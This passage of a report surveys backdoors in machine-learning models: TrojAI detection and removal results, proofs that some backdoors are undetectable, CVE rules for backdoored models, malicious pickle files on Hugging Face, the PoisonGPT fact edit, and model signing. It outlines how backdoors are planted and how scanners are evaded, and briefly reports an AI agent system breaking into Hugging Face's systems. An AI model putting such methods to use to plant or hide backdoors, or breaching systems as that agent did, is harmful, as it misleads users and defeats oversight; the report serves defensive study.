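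The testers also searched one round's traffic-sign models for small patches resembling the planted triggers. Some patches had in effect rediscovered a planted trigger. None of the others fooled a model more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost always. The testers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. Yet in the executive summary, Reese and colleagues write that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one.

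The executive summary is more accurate on this point. An attacker can deliberately plant a less reliable backdoor, in which case reliability no longer distinguishes sabotage from accident. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal intent either. The difference matters a great deal to a supplier accused of sabotage, but it may not matter to a buyer deciding whether to use the model, since anyone who knows the pattern can make the model fail in either case.

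### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors would reduce the misses and false alarms, but only up to a point. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find. An efficient detector is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem, so a detector with unlimited time might still find them.

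Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check who issued a software update. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. If nobody can forge signatures without the key, as the proof assumes, an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An inspector who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

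The second construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower family of models, which compute a set of randomly chosen features and then learn how to combine them. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. This construction assumes that no efficient method can tell these numbers from truly random ones.

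The proof shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The backdoors in TrojAI's test models came mostly from poisoned data, and the second construction does not cover ordinary deep networks of the kind TrojAI tested. A scanner can therefore still catch backdoors planted by less sophisticated attackers, but it can't certify that a model from a highly capable and dishonest trainer is clean.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrowed the implications further. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker's secret rule V enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. After training, let h(x) = 1 whenever the model shows the hidden behaviour. If the backdoor fails on at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and goes off on at most a share ε₀ of the others, then

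Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

The model has learned the attacker's rule through training. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and failed when it was cryptographically hard.

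This is of limited help to a buyer, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer normally doesn't have. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. The result doesn't cover a dishonest trainer who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers.

### Trying to remove backdoors

Reese and colleagues drew a practical lesson from the 2022 proof: a defender who can't be sure of finding a backdoor might still be able to disable it. IARPA extended TrojAI that year with a second phase that included removal, and the testers ran contests for it in 2024. They scored entries by "fidelity":

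(A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If treatment cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On traffic-sign models, the contractor SRI reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. The attack still worked about 7% of the time. SRI's method corrects the network's internal signals as the network runs, so the backdoor remains in the original weights.

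Language models were much harder to treat. In the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry scored 0.52 and left the attacks working 66% of the time on average. That score overstates how well the treatment worked, because the average includes clean models, which lose points only if treatment makes them less capable. Another entry reduced the attacks' success rate to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing. The report's claim that complete removal remains unsolved is well supported.

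### The programme's view of its own results

Reese and colleagues also call large language models a "security crisis" and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. They have reason to worry, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. But they describe their own work on language models as introductory, and it left out reasoning models, AI agents and the largest systems. Their work therefore supports only the weaker claim that detection is unproven for such models.

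Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", though the word "crisis" also suggests that attacks are under way. Tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods had found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors can miss a lot.

Reese and colleagues' largest claim for TrojAI is that it helped turn backdoors from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. IARPA evidently already saw a security concern in 2019, when it funded the work. The programme gave researchers a large shared collection of test models, and Reese and colleagues expect other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to continue the work. They admit that they engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped. Their chapter on impact mostly describes harm that could happen, such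 as power cuts or deaths on the battlefield, and names no company or agency that has adopted a TrojAI detector. The programme may well have raised awareness, but the evidence for how much comes from its own account.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining detectors from one team, though the advantage was less consistent on the second hidden set. Reese and colleagues recommend that a specialist team or certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering of inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring, and want organisations to treat the problem as they treat cybersecurity. Most of this is ordinary supply-chain security, but testing the weights is new. Even with TrojAI's detectors available, Reese and colleagues say buyers should always carry out a risk assessment as well.

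## Should a backdoored model be listed as a vulnerability?

Someone who finds a backdoor in a public model has to warn everyone else who uses it. For software, people usually do this with a CVE identifier, and security specialists have argued since 2020 about whether flaws in AI models should get one. Much depends on what people think the identifier is for. If it is only a name, a backdoored model can have one as easily as a web server can. But many organisations treat the CVE list as a list of repairs to make, and a backdoored model can't be patched like code.

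### What a CVE identifier sets in motion

The CVE list began in 1999 with about 1,500 entries. It grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Organisations called numbering authorities assign an identifier to each entry. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products, while others are research groups or national response teams.

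Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's mail server. Under the rules of the CVE Program, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher contacts the numbering authority whose remit fits best, usually the server's supplier. That authority has the right of first refusal.
2. The authority decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the authority declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides instead and can direct another authority to assign one.
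3. The authority publishes a record that identifies at least one affected product and gives the type or cause of the flaw. The record should also list any fixed versions.

Scanner makers then add the affected versions listed in the record to their products, security teams look for those versions on their own machines, and governments and companies set deadlines for patching, which the programme itself does not do. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that vulnerability management is "not driven by vulnerabilities so much as it is driven by CVE ...", so a flaw without an identifier may get no attention in many organisations.

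An identifier also indicates who should fix a flaw. When a communications protocol has a flaw that no program using it can avoid, the protocol gets a single identifier instead of one for each program. Spring and colleagues note that this makes clear that the protocol's designers have to fix it.

Some people in the field think users read too much into the list. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the list exists to solve a naming problem. Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, added that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. On this view, a backdoored model could have an identifier even if nobody knew how to repair it.

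### The 2020 thought experiment

Spring and colleagues, two of whom worked at CERT/CC, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. Academics had published more than 1,900 papers on attacking such systems since 2014, but little of this knowledge reached the people who ran them. Spring and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed 28 organisations and identified a gap in tracking, scoring and responding to vulnerabilities when a machine-learning system is under attack. Spring and colleagues hoped that identifiers would give researchers and security teams a common language.

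The first hypothetical case was giving a CVE identifier to a learning algorithm. CERT/CC had already published a warning about gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attackers' choosing. The warning had a CERT/CC reference number but no CVE identifier.

An identifier would have raised the question of who was responsible. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with a CVE entry, has a standards body responsible for it. Nobody owns gradient descent, which people have used to train neural networks since the late 1980s. CERT/CC also had no list of the products that relied on it, so it would not have known which companies to notify.

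The flaw was hard to score too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it could do in a reasonable worst case. An attacker might be able to exploit this flaw remotely and automatically, without logging in or any action by the user, and might make a self-driving car change lanes and crash. Spring and colleagues arrived at the maximum score of 10.0, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They suspected the scoring system was at fault, because an algorithm has so many uses that its "reasonable" worst case is almost impossible to define.

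Security teams could have done little even if a backdoored model had been given an identifier and a score. Companies rarely reveal which algorithms their products use, so a scanner could not have found the affected products. The only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model. An organisation that had promised to fix every known vulnerability promptly would have had no obvious way to do so.

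Spring and colleagues concluded from the assignment rules of the time that the warning seemed to deserve an identifier. Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, thought it belonged instead in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue of general types of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. The CWE has since gained an AI working group, which, according to Cisco, reviews AI-related submissions. A CWE entry for backdoors would give people a standard description of the problem, but it would not list the models to avoid.

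The second half of the thought experiment gave identifiers to trained models. Ownership is a smaller problem here because a trained model is "fairly clearly a product". The example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known image-recognition models. Security teams could get more specific advice about the shirt than about gradient descent. For instance, a guarded site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

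But there are far more models than algorithms. Each of the two image-recognition models existed in several versions, and other people had built on them. Spring and colleagues estimated that model flaws would add at most several hundred identifiers a year to the roughly 20,000 the programme was then assigning. They wrote this before open-weight language models became common, and the number could be much higher now if every fine-tuned copy got its own entry.

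They also expected problems with AI researchers. Every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owners defended it, so every published model would have had an open vulnerability entry. Researchers might have thought this reflected badly on their models and stopped sharing them. AI researchers were also used to publishing attacks without warning anyone, whereas security researchers normally give suppliers time to prepare a fix.

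A few model flaws already had CVE identifiers. One was CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID that Apple fixed by improving the underlying models. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) compares two other cases. Proofpoint's email filter returned such exact scores that attackers could copy the model with relatively few queries, and this flaw received a CVE identifier. Researchers also found a way around Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received only a warning from CERT/CC. Proofpoint could fix its flaw with an ordinary software change, by returning less information. The paper classes the Cylance flaw with design failures that may currently have no solution. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a model flaw is more likely to get an identifier if it has a conventional fix.

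Backdoors would fit the CVE list better than the flaws in the thought experiment. Much of the difficulty there arose because Spring and colleagues chose weaknesses that a great many models share, so users would have learned little from an entry. A backdoor is specific to one model and its descendants. It can also be easier to confirm, because an investigator who knows the trigger can usually activate it repeatedly. By contrast, Cattell and Ghosh point out that people expect machine-learning models to make mistakes, so a report of one wrong answer is nearly useless without statistical support.

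Backdoors still share the other difficulties, and ownership can be worse than in the thought experiment if the supplier is the attacker.

### What the assignment rules allow

The rules that Spring and colleagues used left the definition of a vulnerability largely to the numbering authorities. The CVE Program issued more detailed rules that took effect in August 2024. Three of them bear directly on backdoored models:

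- **Rule 4.1.8:** Numbering authorities "MUST NOT" treat "deliberately malicious code" of a general-purpose kind as a vulnerability.
- **Rule 4.1.9:** "Products that have been modified to become malicious" are ones that "MAY be determined to be a Vulnerability". The examples are trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply-chain compromises.
- **Rule 4.2.3:** Numbering authorities "MUST NOT consider the type of technology" as the sole basis for a decision. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are among the examples.

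The wording of the rules on malicious code and modified products was the same in the 2025 edition, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*. It is unchanged in the current edition, which took effect on 25 August 2026, though the rules are now numbered 4.1.7 and 4.1.8, respectively. The CVE Program lists no change specific to AI among the revisions.

The words in capitals have fixed meanings. "MUST NOT" is a prohibition, while "MAY" leaves the decision to the authority, so it can list a tampered product but doesn't have to. Other rules favor listing. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier. It should do so whether or not a fix exists, so under the rules the lack of a patch is no reason to leave out a backdoored model.

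The flaw must still affect security. The programme's definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. The invented coding model that writes insecure code for one payment product should qualify. A chatbot that recommends a certain brand of car whenever it sees a trigger is a less clear case. It misleads its users, but an authority would have to decide whether it also violates an implicit security policy.

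The rules exclude some of the models in the earlier cases. Authorities must not assign identifiers to flaws that someone planted for research or teaching, which rules out TrojAI's test models. They also should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would normally exclude the outsourced model in *BadNets* because the trainer delivers it to a single buyer. A natural trojan, which nobody planted, could qualify only under the general definition because nobody modified the product to make it malicious.

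### Three cases under the rules

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found in many Linux systems. In early 2024 a developer discovered that someone who had become a trusted maintainer had planted a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor is listed as CVE-2024-3094. It got its identifier before the more detailed rules took effect, but it fits the present rule on modified products exactly. The identifier was also useful because people could check for the affected versions and go back to an earlier, clean release.

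The list has other entries of this kind. CIRCL's *CWE-506*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, includes one for CCleaner, a program for tidying up Windows computers. Two of its builds contained a hidden loader that ran malicious code and tried to send information to the attackers. The identifier, CVE-2017-20201, indicates that the case dates from 2017, but the record did not appear until October 2025.

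An attacker might break into a developer's account on a model-sharing site and replace a popular model's weights with backdoored ones. The rule on modified products fits this case nearly as well as it fits xz. The developer is an honest supplier who would usually get the first chance to assign an identifier and can restore the clean weights.

The list can include a tampered model even if it has the same name and version number as the clean one. In October 2026 CIRCL carried a record for tampered packages from Rank Math, a maker of website software. The record covers only packages that customers obtained during a period confirmed by the company. According to the record, having version 3.0.123 does not by itself establish a compromise. A record for a tampered model could give similar dates. It could also give the bad file's checksum, which would identify exact copies but not those that users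 had since fine-tuned.

The rules don't make clear how many identifiers those fine-tuned copies should get. Products that are vulnerable because they share code get one identifier between them, but each should get its own if they don't share the vulnerable code or the authority is unsure whether they do. It isn't obvious that inherited weights count as shared code, so a literal reading could give fifty fine-tuned copies of one backdoored model fifty identifiers, which would be a lot of work for little benefit. An authority could avoid this by treating the inherited weights as the shared component, but that would stretch the meaning of "code".

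The case for listing is weaker if the attacker uploads the altered model under a similar name from their own account. The developer's official model is unaffected, and the attacker is the supplier of the altered copy. The rule doesn't require the tampering to happen in the official channel, so an authority could still list the copy. But there would be no honest supplier to confirm the problem or issue a replacement.

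Suppose someone releases a coding model under a new name with a backdoor already built in. Nobody has tampered with an existing product, so the nearest rule seems to be the ban on listing general-purpose malicious code. A computer virus is harmful, but it isn't a flaw in somebody's product, and the same could be said of this model. The sensible response is to remove the model from the site hosting it and warn the people who downloaded it.

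The ban does not fit perfectly either, because weights are not program code in the usual sense and the model may be useful when the trigger is absent. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so the attacker probably fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model, and an authority could argue that the result is a modified product. Applying the ban seems closer to the purpose of the rules, but an authority that found the case unclear would have grounds for assigning an identifier.

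### Two companies' arguments

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against listing models. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If the website passes visitors' input to the database unchecked, an attacker may extract private data, but the database is working as designed and the fault is in the website. NVIDIA thinks most attacks on models are similar. Someone who copies a model by sending it many queries, or fools it with an altered image, is exploiting its normal behaviour, and the surrounding application should have restricted access or filtered the input. Malicious code in a model file is likewise a problem for the software that loads the file, and loading flaws already have identifiers, such as PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434.

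For any proposed entry, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed to do its job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. For most attacks the answer to both questions is no, and NVIDIA is right that an entry would then add little, as with one recording that image classifiers can be fooled.

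For a backdoored model, the answer to both questions can be yes. The comparison with a database also fails, because a database with a hidden account for an attacker would not be working as designed. NVIDIA accepts deliberately poisoned training data as an exception. It describes the resulting weights as "a discrete, trackable artifact" and says that backdoored models may warrant CVE-style tracking, although supply-chain measures are often the better answer.

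This exception is too narrow. An attacker can plant the same backdoor by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights, and the user faces the same danger. Yet NVIDIA classes tampered weights as a supply-chain issue, for which it considers CVEs the wrong tool. The CVE rules don't support that distinction, since they include supply-chain compromises as examples of what an authority may list. Supply-chain measures such as provenance checks can stop a company from installing a tampered model, but a company that has already installed one still needs to be told about it.

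Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, says in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that the CVE programme leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets because it has historically dealt only with vulnerabilities, not malicious components. The company wants the programme to adapt.

This claim is too broad as a description of the rules. When Palo Alto Networks published the article in January 2026, authorities had been allowed for more than a year to list products modified to become malicious, and the CCleaner record was three months old. The claim is more accurate for models that were malicious from the start. It may also describe practice fairly, since neither company cites a CVE record for a backdoored model.

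Palo Alto Networks also argues that the traditional approach doesn't work for AI because AI is probabilistic, whereas most security tools assume that software follows fixed rules. This is a good reason to doubt that a malware scanner will find a backdoor, but a weaker reason to doubt that a CVE record could describe one, because a backdoor with a known trigger can be among a model's more predictable faults.

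Both companies want somebody to keep track of backdoored models, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. NVIDIA's stronger objection is that an identifier should lead to a repair. A CVE record could at least name the model, explain how to recognise the bad file and advise users to replace it. This would have little effect unless organisations knew which models they run. Spring and colleagues found in 2020 that organisations often left models out of their inventories, and a scanner can't match a record to an unlisted model.

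### What the programme has done since 2024

Few CVE entries concern AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of all entries) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The rest, about 670 entries (0.52%), involved attacks on AI systems themselves, and disclosures of this kind increased from 2024.

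The 670 don't show how many models were backdoored, because the category also includes attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Maugeri found that some types of attack in NIST's classification were underrepresented. Such attacks may be rare, or people may fail to detect them or to report them as CVEs.

The CVE programme has been working on advice for its numbering authorities. Some members began meeting informally to discuss AI after a conference in 2024. That August, the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme, asked for a charter so that it could vote on a formal working group. By January 2025, the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get identifiers, according to the CVE Board (2025). That spring, the board heard that plans for May included reviewing a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal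 to tag AI-related records.

On 1 October 2025, the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrated on problems such as prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads models. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in models. This is close to NVIDIA's position, and is probably true of the reports that numbering authorities receive. The meeting's minutes do not mention backdoored models. Board members asked for precise guidance on what counts as a vulnerability, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

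In 2026 the programme had a more pressing problem with AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on these tools. Some participants described a tenfold increase in vulnerability reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The forum's notes do not mention the playbook or backdoored models, and the rules that took effect in August contain no new guidance on either.

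Whether a backdoored model is listed therefore still depends largely on the judgment of whoever receives the report. In January the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute in which a supplier did not at first regard a reported flaw in its product as a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. A backdoored model could be listed in the same way, even if its supplier objected. If a consensus then formed that such models should be listed, the programme would have to consider changing its guidance under its own rules.

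## Malicious model files and PoisonGPT: what file scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing AI models, can warn people about a model or remove it without waiting for a CVE identifier, but somebody has to notice the problem first. People have uploaded model files containing malicious code many times, and the site's automatic checks look mainly for such code. In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded a model that gave false information although its file contained no malicious code.

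### How loading a model can run a program

Many developers save their models as pickle files, a Python format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when somebody loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is dangerous. Most of the instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, but one kind fetches a named function from the user's computer, and another calls that function with values from the file.

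A legitimate model file needs to fetch and call functions. For example, it might fetch the function that builds a table of weights and call it with the numbers. A malicious file can do the same, then also fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command. Python treats both calls alike. The command runs before the user has asked the model anything, and the weights themselves may be fine. Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011.

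### What JFrog found in 2024

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran unwanted code when someone loaded them. JFrog, which sells software-security tools, scans new models on the site several times a day. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported that about 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a popular neural-network program that relies on pickle.

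One of the models opened a "reverse shell", which connected the victim's computer to a remote machine so that someone there could send it commands. The remote machine's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After the model disappeared from the site, JFrog found the same code in other uploads with different addresses. One of these uploads carried a warning not to download it. JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake passwords as bait and let it connect, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

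JFrog wrote that its count covered only models with "real, harmful payloads", but the same article says that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who are rewarded for finding flaws. Some payloads only opened the calculator. JFrog later told Ars Technica by email that ten of the roughly 100 models were truly malicious (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024). The reverse shells, which give a stranger control of someone's computer, may also have been researchers' work, though they go well beyond a harmless test.

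Ars Technica also reported that Hugging Face had detected none of the 100. When its scanner did flag a file, the site marked it "unsafe" but still let people download it.

JFrog and Ars Technica both called the reverse shell a backdoor. That is correct in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, but these were malicious model files rather than backdoored models.

### Safer formats, scanners and loaders

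Hugging Face had already released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022, which stores the weights as plain numbers and has no instruction for calling a function. Independent auditors have examined it. Hugging Face also built a service that converts old models automatically, but Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that most developers ignored its offers to convert their models. The security company HiddenLayer also found a way to hijack models that people submitted to the service, as Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reported.

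The two main defences for files still in pickle format are scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners read a file's instructions without running them and usually check the functions the file calls against a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can get past such a list by using a function that isn't on it, or by calling a listed one indirectly. Restricted loaders allow only functions on an approved list. PyTorch introduced one in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6.

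The approved list is safer but less convenient. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (each a model's page and files on the site) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's loader didn't allow. The makers of Flair, a text-processing library, had turned off the restriction so that people could load their models.

The restricted loader also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records one, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. It let a malicious file run code even if the user had chosen the restricted mode. The finder's report, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe, so careful users were relying on it.

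The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had also relied on PyTorch's restricted mode to repair an earlier flaw. But Corgea, a security company, notes that vLLM installed PyTorch 2.5.1 by default, so the repair didn't work. PyTorch's maintainers fixed the underlying flaw in version 2.6.0. In January 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same loader, which let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code.

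These failures were serious, but they were ordinary software flaws, like the ones in llama.cpp. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found more such flaws in other loading methods advertised as secure, and several led to new CVE entries. These flaws showed that a format based on plain data isn't automatically safe if it has to recreate a whole model and not just its weights.

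### Where these defences stand in 2026

Pickle is declining among new models but still common among old ones. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference between the two figures doesn't directly measure the decline, because the earlier survey included repositories of any age. People keep downloading the old files, and many developers who switch to safetensors leave the pickle version online.

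False alarms are a problem because users who keep seeing them may start to ignore warnings. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the files in their survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless. The survey covered only popular repositories, and malicious uploads often have few downloads, so it could have missed malicious files elsewhere on the site.

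The scanners also miss some attacks. None of the three that Qin and colleagues compared could scan certain unusually packaged files that machine-learning programs would still load. One scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of another attack, which changed the function that a code number in the file referred to. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges whether each function call has a legitimate purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Attackers haven't yet had much time to adapt to DITTO, but the result suggests that scanners could still improve a lot.

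### PoisonGPT

Mithril Security's model would have passed even a perfect scanner of this kind. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how the company changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally.

The company used ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for correcting facts in a trained model without retraining it. ROME treats one table of weights as a memory that connects a subject with what the model has learned about it. It calculates a small change to that table so that the chosen subject leads to a new answer. The change is called "rank-one" because it comes from multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row, which limits the effect on other subjects.

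Mithril uploaded the result under the name EleuterAI, leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. The trigger was the subject of the question, so an ordinary user could set off the hidden behaviour by accident.

To show that testing would miss the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that the models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic statements about groups of people and has no questions about the moon. A single benchmark also can't show that every other fact was intact. The result does support the narrower point, which *BadNets* had made about its buyer's validation set, that good scores on one set of questions are weak evidence about the answers to others.

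According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules on deceptive content. The model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that the model would give false information. Huynh thought most people who downloaded the model knew what it was. Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face acted because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, which an attacker would not have done.

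The demonstration also advertised AICert, an open-source tool that Mithril was about to launch. AICert would use secure hardware to prove that a model came from a particular dataset and training program, and the article invited readers to join a waiting list. Vice called PoisonGPT a "promotional stunt". Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that the framing helped Mithril advertise, and that the company had actually shown how little users know about training data. Hugging Face nevertheless agreed that provenance was a key issue, and admitted that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

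Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't said it would upload the model. Huynh told Vice that more coordination could have been useful "to properly market our findings", which lends some support to the complaint about advertising.

The criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine the technical result. Mithril's wider warnings have less support. Huynh and Hardouin had changed one answer in a fairly weak model, but they imagined a government pushing a poisoned model to the top of a public ranking and destabilizing entire democracies.

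Users also didn't need AICert to avoid this trick. Hugging Face already let only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's real page, so a user who checked the spelling of the name was safe. The user could also have compared the weights with EleutherAI's original. Proof of the training process would matter more for a model released under a new name, which has no original to compare against.

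Attackers have since used lookalike pages on real victims. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* describes a fake OpenAI page that spread password-stealing software. The attacker used a malicious loading script and did not change the model's answers.

### What a signature proves

Developers can sign their models so that users can tell a genuine copy from an altered one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the usual procedure. The developer's software computes a hash of each model file (a checksum that is practically impossible to forge), lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

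CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is a framework for doing this consistently. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group with more than 40 partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) summarises its three stages:

1. The developer signs the model's files, so that users can detect unauthorised changes.
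2. Everyone who adapts the model adds a signature linked to the earlier ones, so that users can trace a fine-tuned copy back to its source.
3. Signed statements about the model go with it, and organisations set rules about which statements they require before using a model.

Suppose a developer called Alder signs a coding model whose weights file has a hash beginning 7c1e. The table shows what a user's software would report in four situations.

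| What happened | Result of the check | Is the model clean? |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads Alder's clean model | Valid, signed by Alder | Yes |
| An intruder replaces the weights on the hosting site | Fails, because the new file's hash begins b940 | No |
| A stranger called Aldor uploads a backdoored copy and signs it | Valid, signed by Aldor | No |
| A contractor poisons Alder's training data, and Alder signs the result without noticing | Valid, signed by Alder | No |

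Signing model files works very well against an intruder who tampers with them after release. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. If developers had signed their models, users could have checked this themselves.

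The signature helps against Aldor only if the user has told the software to accept only Alder. It doesn't help against the contractor, because in that case 7c1e is the hash of a backdoored model. A match proves only that the user has received the model exactly as Alder released it.

Software has the same problem. HiddenLayer gives the example of SolarWinds, whose network-management product shipped with malicious code and a valid signature. Victims trusted the software partly because of the signature. HiddenLayer, which sells model-security products, concludes that users need scanning as well as signing. That makes sense for the SolarWinds code, but a file scanner would also find nothing in Alder's model.

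People who promote signing have generally been open about this limit. Google (2023) wrote that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. The signing package *model-signing 1.1.1* is described only as a way to verify that nobody has tampered with the model after training.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials records what went into a model. SPDX 3.0, a standard for such records, has a section for AI. Verma and Patel say in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that this section covers a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies.

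If Alder's contractor poisoned a dataset called Checkout-9, an accurate bill of materials would list the dataset but would not show that it was poisoned. The bill would therefore not prevent the attack, but it could help with a recall. Once somebody discovered the poisoning, every company that used a model trained on Checkout-9 could find that out from the bill.

A dishonest supplier can also leave things out. An attacker who copied Mithril's method could list GPT-J's original training data and not mention the edit. To address this, Google proposed SLSA, a system in which the build computers themselves record and sign all of a product's inputs, so that nobody has to rely on the supplier's account. AICert took a similar approach. But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that claims about a model's training are still rarely cryptographically tied to the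 model.

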